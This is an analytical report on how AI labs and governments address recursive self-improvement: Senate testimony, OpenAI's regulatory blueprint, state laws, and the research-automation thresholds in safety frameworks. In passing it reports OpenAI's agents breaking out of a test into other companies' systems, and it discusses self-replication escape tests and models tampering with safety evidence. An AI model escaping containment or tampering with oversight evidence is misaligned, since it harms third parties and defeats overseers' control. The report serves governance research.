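If shareholders can do little to slow a company's research, governments will probably have to set any binding limit. Companies have been explaining AI to American lawmakers since at least 30 November 2016, when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it. The subcommittee's chairman, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the first hearing in Congress solely on AI. Zoph and Le had published their architecture search earlier that month.

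The two company witnesses mostly introduced the field. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, called the hearing an important first opportunity for senators to understand AI's possible effects. He recommended open basic research, public contests to measure progress, and early attention to safety. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a history of AI and offered to help policymakers realise its benefits. Neither asked Congress to limit or monitor AI that helps to build AI. They had little reason to, because the newest example of such AI chose filter sizes for an image-classification network.

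### Self-replication in 2023

Sam Altman testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. His written statement, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces, opened with OpenAI's founding belief in the promise of safe AI. According to the transcript that Hendrix (2023) published, Senator John Kennedy later asked the witnesses which rules they would make, and Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could replicate itself and escape onto outside computers.

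Self-replication differs from self-improvement. A model that replicates copies its own files to another computer and runs there. The copies can do more work than the original alone, but none is more capable than the original. The danger is that people can no longer find every copy and switch it off. A self-improving system builds a different, more capable model, and it could do this entirely within the company's own data centre, on chips that managers assigned to the job.

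A test for self-replication can therefore miss self-improvement, and vice versa. A model that fails the identity check needed to rent a server might still halve the time its makers need to train the next model. The two abilities are related, since an automated researcher is most useful when thousands of copies run at once, but in that case the company makes the copies on purpose.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to have people try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their models before release, and to give significant attention to several risks. The listed risks included models' capacity to copy themselves, but not self-improvement. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and included no penalty for breaking them.

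Dario Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee four days later. In his written statement, he grouped the risks by how soon they might arrive and focused most on the possibility that AI would help people make biological weapons within two or three years. In the long term, he wrote, people might struggle to control AI systems as they became more autonomous and acted directly on the world. That danger covers what a self-improving system might do, but he attributed it to autonomy in general rather than to AI that builds AI.

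Senators heard a narrower warning than the companies had published, which is a little odd because OpenAI and Anthropic had both written about AI speeding up its own development only a few months earlier. One likely reason the testimony focused on self-replication is that a test for it already existed. Before releasing GPT-4 that March, OpenAI had let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, check whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and the model had proved ineffective at it. Nobody had a comparable test for how much a model accelerated research, so witnesses had less to propose to legislators who wanted a rule.

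### A different tone in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that he and executives from Microsoft, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong called this a notable shift for some of them. Altman had proposed a licensing agency two years earlier, but when Cruz asked him at the hearing about a European-style system of prior approval, he said it would be disastrous.

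In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He expected truly transformative AI by about the end of 2026, and argued that with so little time, the United States had to both stay ahead of China and quickly learn how to check the systems it was building. He called for tighter controls on chip exports and for government capacity to test models.

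### Naming the risk in 2026

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which used the term RSI throughout. The company wrote that RSI might become the defining safety and governance challenge of the coming decade. Around that time Altman was in Washington to meet policymakers, including the Speaker of the House and the leader of the House Democrats.

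Anthropic published its own essay on self-improvement two days later. Clark told Axios that the best approach had always been to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming. He wanted lawmakers to know about RSI before they started hearing the term often, and Anthropic planned to brief them over the following months. He was preparing them for a benefit as well as a hazard, and called faster AI progress especially promising for science and medicine.

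| Date | Who, and where | What they raised | How it came up | Benefit or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2016 | Brockman and Horvitz, Senate | AI research and its uses; no request about self-improvement | Prepared statements | Mostly benefit |
| May 2023 | Altman, Senate | Self-replication | Answer to a question | Risk |
| July 2023 | Seven companies, White House | Self-replication | Written commitments | Risk |
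| July 2023 | Amodei, Senate | Losing control of autonomous AI | Prepared statement | Risk |
| May 2025 | Altman, Senate | Light regulation, American leadership | Prepared remarks and answers | Mostly benefit |
| June 2025 | Clark, House | Very powerful AI arriving soon | Testimony | Both |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, policy blueprint | RSI, by name | Written proposal | Mostly risk |
| Sept 2026 | Altman and Amodei, UN Security Council | Danger to humanity, need for cooperation | Briefing | Mostly risk |

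The warnings have fluctuated over time. Altman was more willing to accept regulation in 2023 than in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 he was talking about slowing down. The companies' testimony also varied with the title of the hearing. They talked about dangers at a Senate session on oversight, and about chips and power plants at one on winning a race.

### How OpenAI's blueprint would work

OpenAI proposed that Congress require the largest AI developers to evaluate their progress toward RSI and publish reports on how they "responsibly track" it. They could remove trade secrets and security details. The rest of the plan depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. It would work roughly like this:

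1. CAISI develops ways to measure progress toward RSI, with help from companies, universities and security agencies.
2. Companies give CAISI their own measurements.
3. Outside assessors, whom CAISI has certified, check the measurements periodically. They also look at the powerful models that a company uses internally.
4. CAISI tells policymakers what the results mean, and elected governments decide whether to respond.

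The periodic checks matter because a company can use a model it never sells to build the next one. Inspections that start only just before a product launch would come too late. OpenAI acknowledged that evaluations before release might not show governments enough.

But the blueprint includes no way to stop the development or release of a model. OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", but CAISI would only evaluate models and recommend precautions, and developers would still decide whether to release them. If CAISI lacked the time or staff to finish an evaluation by the deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The deadline would keep the agency from delaying a product for years, but it would also weaken the government's check whenever Congress cut the agency's budget. According to a summary quoted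 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it is unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to deploy.

In a markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the obligations are presented as a list but have to be met in order, with prerequisites that are left unstated. For example, companies can't hire certified assessors until CAISI has written the standards for certifying them, and CAISI can't do that without money and specialists. OpenAI did propose expanding CAISI in phases, so the criticism is strongest on timing. A plan that takes several years to set up may not be ready by March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher.

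OpenAI's definition of RSI is also unsettled. The blueprint used the term for AI development "itself accelerated by AI". In September Chris Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the research AI agents were already doing "is not recursive self-improvement". He meant the fully autonomous kind, which he said OpenAI should not pursue "unless and until it can be done safely". A company could pick whichever meaning suited it, so a law would have to require particular numbers, such as the factor by which AI accelerated development or the share of work that no person reviewed.

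Lehane also went further than the blueprint. He wanted shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and wrote that if a company couldn't meet them without slowing down, safety should come first. In June OpenAI had proposed compulsory reports only for incidents involving deployed models. After its own agents broke out of a test and into other companies' systems, Lehane wanted companies to notify the victims of such break-ins even when they happened during development. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support. Endorsements are easier to check than a general wish for regulation, although OpenAI gave these after the legislature had passed the bills.

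### Altman's remarks and his international forum

In July 2026 Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed pacing with White House officials. "We've talked about the need to pace it as the models get more capable," he said, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He also said OpenAI had helped word a statement in which employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support a way of slowing development. He wasn't under oath and didn't offer a date or a limit, but his remarks differed greatly from what he had told the Senate fourteen months earlier.

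In the *Financial Times*, Altman had meanwhile proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets, and those that didn't could lose it. Axios compared the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and which Altman had cited to senators in 2023.

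The nuclear bargain also trades access for inspection, but its inspectors can weigh uranium, and there is no agreed way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. The incentive would work best on countries that depend on American models. China has its own models, so it has less to lose by staying out. A company building its next model in private might not care much whether it could sell the current one abroad.

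Amodei proposed a federal agency modeled on the one that regulates aviation. It would have the power from its first day to block a model's release, which OpenAI's version of CAISI lacks. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, instead preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, beginning with voluntary reviews. Blocking a release, however, wouldn't by itself stop a company from using the model for its own research.

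Amodei also doubted that governments could keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello.

### How governments answered

On 21 September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries,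 possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

The leaders did not mention self-improvement, although they cited warnings that AI could develop faster than people learn to manage it. Their proposed institution could in principle treat automated AI research as one of its thresholds. But the testing they asked for would take place before deployment, so it could miss a model that a company used only internally. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed that week's calls for pacing and coordination but said more was needed. He wanted governments to license AI companies before they develop a system, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement in particular.

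Neither the United States nor China signed. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which was a problem for Altman, whose forum needs American leadership. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, where Clark had spoken in July 2023 about AI's safety problems and the political power it gives to companies (Clark, 2023). Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman told the council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

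On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined six governments, including France and Canada, in a *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control, and to independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. Anthropic began its roadshow the following day with a video that included a prediction that Claude would find compute multipliers by itself. The emphasis clearly differed between the two audiences, though investors could also read about the dangers in the prospectus.

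### What state law requires inside a company

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, already covers models that a company keeps for its own use. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review those risks before using a model extensively in-house, and send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of them, normally every three months.

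New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, also covers internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

Neither law requires a company to measure how much AI speeds up its research. California defines a catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. A company whose research had doubled in speed would have to report the change only if it came up in an assessment of such a risk. The public doesn't see the summaries. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

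OpenAI supports both laws and wants Congress to base a national law on them, which would override state rules on the same risks. The blueprint's list of minimum requirements leaves out the regular summaries on internal use, although its outside assessors would examine internal models. Companies could end up with stricter or looser duties, depending on whether Congress passed the whole plan or only the parts that companies find easy.

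Even the legislators behind the state laws don't think statutes will be quick enough. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves that outsiders could verify. They said this would not replace government action. Three months earlier, OpenAI had instead asked governments to decide the pace.

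### Do the rules favour large companies?

Critics suspect that big AI companies want regulation because it would hurt their smaller rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. If audits and lawyers cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, warned senators that heavy requirements might keep out small companies without making anyone safer. Axios made a similar point about the 2026 proposals, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require.

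Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment accused OpenAI of wanting no effective rules. He called its earlier set of policy ideas, from April 2026, "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). He thought the proposals required such large changes to society that they wouldn't happen without a serious political effort, and suggested that the industry spend its lobbying money on promoting them. The June blueprint is more specific, which answers part of his complaint.

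OpenAI has answered the charge of regulatory capture fairly consistently. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that new laws shouldn't hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. Lehane wrote in 2026 that the rules should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He also argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because those laboratories now largely write their own rules. The state laws support the claim about small companies, since a start-up below California's revenue threshold is exempt from the strictest duties. Whether public standards would reduce the concentration of power depends on how much influence the laboratories have over them, and the blueprint would have the laboratories help CAISI design the measurements of RSI.

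Exempting small companies creates a different problem for regulating self-improving AI. A rule based on revenue would not cover a start-up like Recursive Superintelligence, which launched with nothing to sell, until it had succeeded. Lehane prefers a test based on a model's capability, which could in principle cover such a company, but only once somebody has worked out how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement.

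## Safety frameworks: automated AI research as a danger threshold

Legislators have not yet quantified how much automation of AI research is too much, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds in their own safety frameworks. At these thresholds, the companies would tighten security, justify themselves in writing or stop. The thresholds differ between companies, and Anthropic has revised its own four times since October 2024.

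### The first frameworks

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered existing models. ASL-3 would cover models that made a catastrophic attack substantially easier, or that passed half of a list of self-replication tasks. Each level required security measures before Anthropic trained such a model, and further measures before it released one. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

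Automated research came up only in a list of guesses about ASL-4. Anthropic thought that level might include a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Its concern was that someone might steal the model and misuse it, rather than that the model might speed up Anthropic's own research.

OpenAI treated the danger as more serious that December, in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The company scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including autonomy. A model scored critical on autonomy if it could "conduct AI research fully autonomously", for example by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI feared that such a model could set off the intelligence explosion that Good had described. It would not release a model that still scored above medium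 with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing one that still scored critical.

A change that doubles computing efficiency is a 2x compute multiplier. In 2023, OpenAI's example of a reason to stop amounted to a model finding a compute multiplier on its own. In its 2026 roadshow, Anthropic described much the same event to investors as an advantage.

### Two years of progress in one

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, added the company's first formal threshold for automated research. A model would cross it if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

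Anthropic put a number on the second. It looked at the effective computing behind the world's most capable model, and estimated that between early 2018 and early 2024 three things had multiplied it each year:

4.2 (more physical computing) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements made after training) ≈ 35

Because these gains multiply, two average years of progress come to 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic saw or projected that much growth in one year.

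| | Physical computing | Algorithms | After training | Total growth | Average years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year, 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 2.8x | 3x | 35x | 1 |
| Fast year that falls short | 5x | 8x | 5x | 200x | 1.5 |
| Year that meets the threshold | 6x | 14x | 15x | 1,260x | 2 |

The last column is log(total growth) ÷ log(35). The fast year produces nearly six times as much growth as an average year but only 1.5 times as much progress, so it doesn't count.

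A company that bought 150 times as many chips in an otherwise average year would reach 1,260x even if AI did no research. Anthropic corrected this weakness in 2026 by requiring that automation plausibly explain much of the increase.

A model that crossed the threshold needed at least the ASL-3 security standard, which protects against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic expected to require more, especially if research accelerated dramatically. It also expected to write an "affirmative case", an argument, supported by evidence, that the model wasn't pursuing goals of its own. If the required security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training of equally or more capable models.

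In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI research. For AI R&D-4, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. For AI R&D-5, it required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to stop thieves working for a government.

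### Why a company may find out too late

Suppose research has just doubled in speed. Effective computing grows 2.4-fold in an average quarter, and at double speed it grows 5.9-fold. But effective computing can't be measured directly, so suppose the company's estimate may be too high or too low by a factor of two. The estimate could then be anywhere from 1.2x to 4.9x for an average quarter and from 3x to 11.8x for a doubled one, so an estimate of 4x would be consistent with either.

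After six months the two ranges no longer overlap, and the company can be fairly sure. But by then it has made a full year's progress and may have done only six months' work on its safeguards. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by including projected growth. That allows an earlier decision, but a projection is easier to dispute, particularly inside a company that would have to delay a product because of it.

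Someone then has to work out the cause. A company may have hired more researchers and bought more chips in the same year that it gave its staff better AI tools, and it can't observe how it would have done without the tools. The 2024 measure also tracked the world's most capable model, which might belong to a competitor that keeps its methods secret.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. OpenAI replaced the trial version of its own framework in April 2025. The new version dropped autonomy as a separate category and made "AI self-improvement" one of three areas it tracked, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

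| Framework | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024, lower level | "Could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Stronger security and limits on release; a hold on development was one option if these weren't ready |
| Google DeepMind, 2024, upper level | Could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" | The same, with stricter security |
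| OpenAI, 2025, High | As useful as "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, 2025, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | Stronger security, and a written safety case before wide release |
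| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | Can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

A laboratory can cross one of these thresholds without crossing another. If AI tripled the overall speed of research, the company would be past Anthropic's twofold threshold but well short of the fivefold threshold at which OpenAI would halt. DeepMind's 2024 example is harder to place because the result depends on what counts as algorithmic progress. Tripling only the pace of algorithmic progress in Anthropic's average year would give growth of 2.8³ × 4.2 × 3 ≈ 277x, which is below Anthropic's threshold. If improvements made after training also count as algorithmic progress, growth would be about 2,500x, well above the threshold.

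DeepMind's revisions made its lower threshold vaguer but widened the framework's scope. From September 2025, DeepMind also called for a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that reached the research thresholds. Covering internal use matters because an automated researcher can do most of its work inside the company without being sold.

The frameworks Meta and xAI published in 2025 had no threshold for automated AI research. Meta's covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. xAI's addressed loss of control, but one of its main tests was whether a model lied less than half the time on a benchmark for dishonesty, which doesn't measure how much the model speeds up research.

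### Version 3.0 and the pledge to halt

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. Until then, it had committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and not to train or release dangerous models if it could not. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the safety measures Anthropic planned to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

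The second group contains most of the demanding measures. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even governments couldn't steal or misuse the model, that the developer's chief executive couldn't misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It warns that by then AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis and may be able to tamper with the evidence.

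Anthropic said it would research unusually strong security measures, log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, assess how Claude behaves, and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. It also said it would publish its progress.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to find more ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that had run from April to September. Another goal was less demanding because it only required Anthropic to launch some security research projects, and Anthropic marked it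 complete within six weeks.

**Risk reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes an assessment of how dangerous its models are, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. This review may be a useful extra check, but Anthropic advises in its own policy that this kind of evidence be treated with great suspicion once models become more capable.

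**External review.** If a report covers models past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must show an almost complete copy to an outside reviewer. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and must be free to publish criticism. Anthropic has been getting reviews before the rule requires them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The 2025 policy only required Anthropic to ask outside experts for input, so this kind of public disagreement is an improvement that came with the new policy.

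### When Anthropic would still have to stop

Version 3.0 kept some commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the research threshold, and an appendix makes them depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
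| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | Nothing under these commitments |

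The last row is an inference from the other three, and it describes the most likely situation, because laboratories keep their unreleased models secret and "clear evidence" and "strong evidence" will be hard to get. Anthropic would also lose the most by halting in this situation. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice with Anthropic.

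In November, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it had met the research threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Meeting the threshold did not oblige it to stop anything. Under the 2025 policy, the projected acceleration would probably have counted as AI R&D-5, and Anthropic would have had to either show that it could keep a government from stealing the model or pause training.

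Even then, Anthropic might have been able to lower its requirements. Since 2024, a footnote in its policy had allowed this if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic admitted the risk and lobbied the US government to act. In 2023, Anthropic had written that other companies' dangerous models didn't make its own acceptable. It expected to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being on course to cause an imminent catastrophe. The exception for competitors, which began as a measure for such emergencies, eventually shaped the whole policy.

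### A threshold that kept moving

Version 3.0 also dropped the test of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. It kept only the test of whether a model could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI in general was improving twice as fast or only that researchers were twice as productive.

Anthropic chose the first meaning on 2 April, in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The two meanings differ a lot, because researchers who get twice as much done still have to wait for chips. Under a second test that Anthropic added, its models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

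Anthropic also changed the baseline, and would now compare actual progress with what it would have expected without significant help from AI. In its example, computing and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9x. At double that rate of progress, a year's gain would be 9 × 9 = 81x.

On 8 July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic added the condition that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it had seen without significant AI help. Suppose the best past rate was 9x a year, but the easy discoveries have run out and people working alone would now manage only 3x, so AI makes up the difference and keeps growth at 9x. Anthropic could have declared the threshold met under the April wording, because 9x is two years of expected progress in one (3 × 3). Under the July wording, progress would have to reach 81x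 a year, which is two years at the best past rate in one (9 × 9).

Anthropic's reason for the change was sensible. It wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and progress may well stay steady if AI only offsets a slowdown. But in this example AI is responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold. A laboratory could come to depend heavily on automated researchers, and face all the problems of checking their work, before it crossed the policy's threshold.

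### Kaplan's defence and the critics

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended version 3.0 to *Time* magazine on the day it came out. He said it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic made the same case in the policy, arguing that if careful developers pause, the least careful set the pace and the careful can no longer do useful safety research on the best models.

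If four laboratories had equally dangerous models and one stopped while the others carried on as before, a quarter of the danger would go away. For Kaplan to be right, Anthropic's presence at the frontier has to reduce the danger from the other three by at least as much as its own models add, through safety research, influence on governments or setting an example. That's possible, but nobody has a figure for the reduction, and Anthropic is estimating it while its business depends on the answer.

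*Time* described the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge, and critics objected that a promise to stop only when others do does not limit a race. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, found the change understandable but worrying. He thought that without fixed thresholds that trigger action, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

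The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, took a position between the two. Its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It welcomes the roadmap and the reports, though both still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In 2025 OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of the measures might depend on what others did.

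### Setting the warnings beside the revisions

If public warnings had shaped these commitments, stricter rules should have tended to follow graver statements. The table compares their dates. The last row refers to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a public appeal to slow down.

| Public statement | Nearest revision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023: Anthropic warns of feedback loops in AI research | September 2023: version 1.0 | Stricter |
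| October 2024: Amodei publishes a long essay on AI's benefits | Four days later: version 2.0, with the first research threshold | Mixed: new threshold, more flexible testing |
| May 2025: Altman tells senators that requiring prior approval would be disastrous | Three weeks earlier: OpenAI makes self-improvement a tracked category | More attention to the risk |
| December 2025: Kaplan describes letting AI train itself as "the ultimate risk" | February 2026: version 3.0 | Looser on halting, stricter on reporting |
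| June 2026: Anthropic warns that AI may soon build its successor | July 2026: version 3.4 | Narrower threshold |
| November 2026: Amodei appeals for pacing | None by 2 December | No change |

The first row fits the pattern best, because Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned to make such a commitment and then made it. The later rows don't fit. Anthropic's first research threshold came days after an optimistic essay, and two of its most serious warnings came before revisions that loosened its requirements. Within three months of warning about the ultimate risk, the same man defended dropping the pledge to halt.

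A few dates are weak evidence, because Anthropic issues warnings so often that nearly every revision comes soon after one, and because staff may have spent months drafting a policy before announcing it. The last row may also change. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January. The July version was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, three weeks after declaring the research threshold met.

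### Four other explanations

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It looks as if the company moved the threshold just before reaching it. Crossing AI R&D-4 wouldn't have stopped training, however. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had activated in May 2025 for other reasons, and an affirmative case, which Anthropic was already preparing in the form of reports on sabotage risk. AI R&D-5 had the more demanding requirements. Anthropic may well have expected to reach that threshold too, but nothing it published in February shows that it did.

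Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and the growth of the exception for competitors since 2023 supports this. A company's stated reason isn't always its real one, but Anthropic's claim that it couldn't risk stopping alone is more believable because more flattering explanations were available.

California's SB 53 came into force eight weeks before version 3.0. The law's fines made it riskier to promise to halt training, so a company's lawyers might well prefer goals to commitments. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, which weakens this explanation, since the state could enforce that document and leave the voluntary policy alone. Anthropic cited the law only as a success, because it had hoped that policies like its own would influence legislation. The timing fits a legal motive, but there is no direct evidence of one.

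In explaining the rewrite of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests could not show whether a model was dangerous. Its main example was biology, where models passed the quick tests and slower laboratory trials finished only after newer models had come out. In July, it said the threshold for automated AI research had also "proven difficult to operationalize".

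This explains the repeated rewording well, but it explains the end of the pledge only when combined with the old rule for doubtful cases. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. As the tests became less conclusive, that rule would have required stronger safeguards increasingly often. Anthropic wrote that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. It considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

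## Company measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's policy includes a test of whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress, so the company has to measure that pace. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how much AI contributes to building AI. Most of these figures cover what is easiest to count, such as lines of code or hours of computer time. Using them to estimate how fast the models improve requires several more assumptions.

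### Anthropic's June essay

The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Its best-known figure is the share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude, which had passed 80% by May 2026. That share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experiments, while the 80% covers only code that went into production.

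The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives the comparison period as 2021–2025, which is a little loose, because output was flat from 2021 to 2024 but had started to climb in 2025. Favaro and Clark warned that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

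In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR objected to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its sample size and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

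The rest of the evidence is about what Claude can do. METR measures the longest software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, a model released a year later managed an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours a year after that. Over the last of those years, the task length doubled every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. If the trend held, it would reach weeks of human work in 2027.

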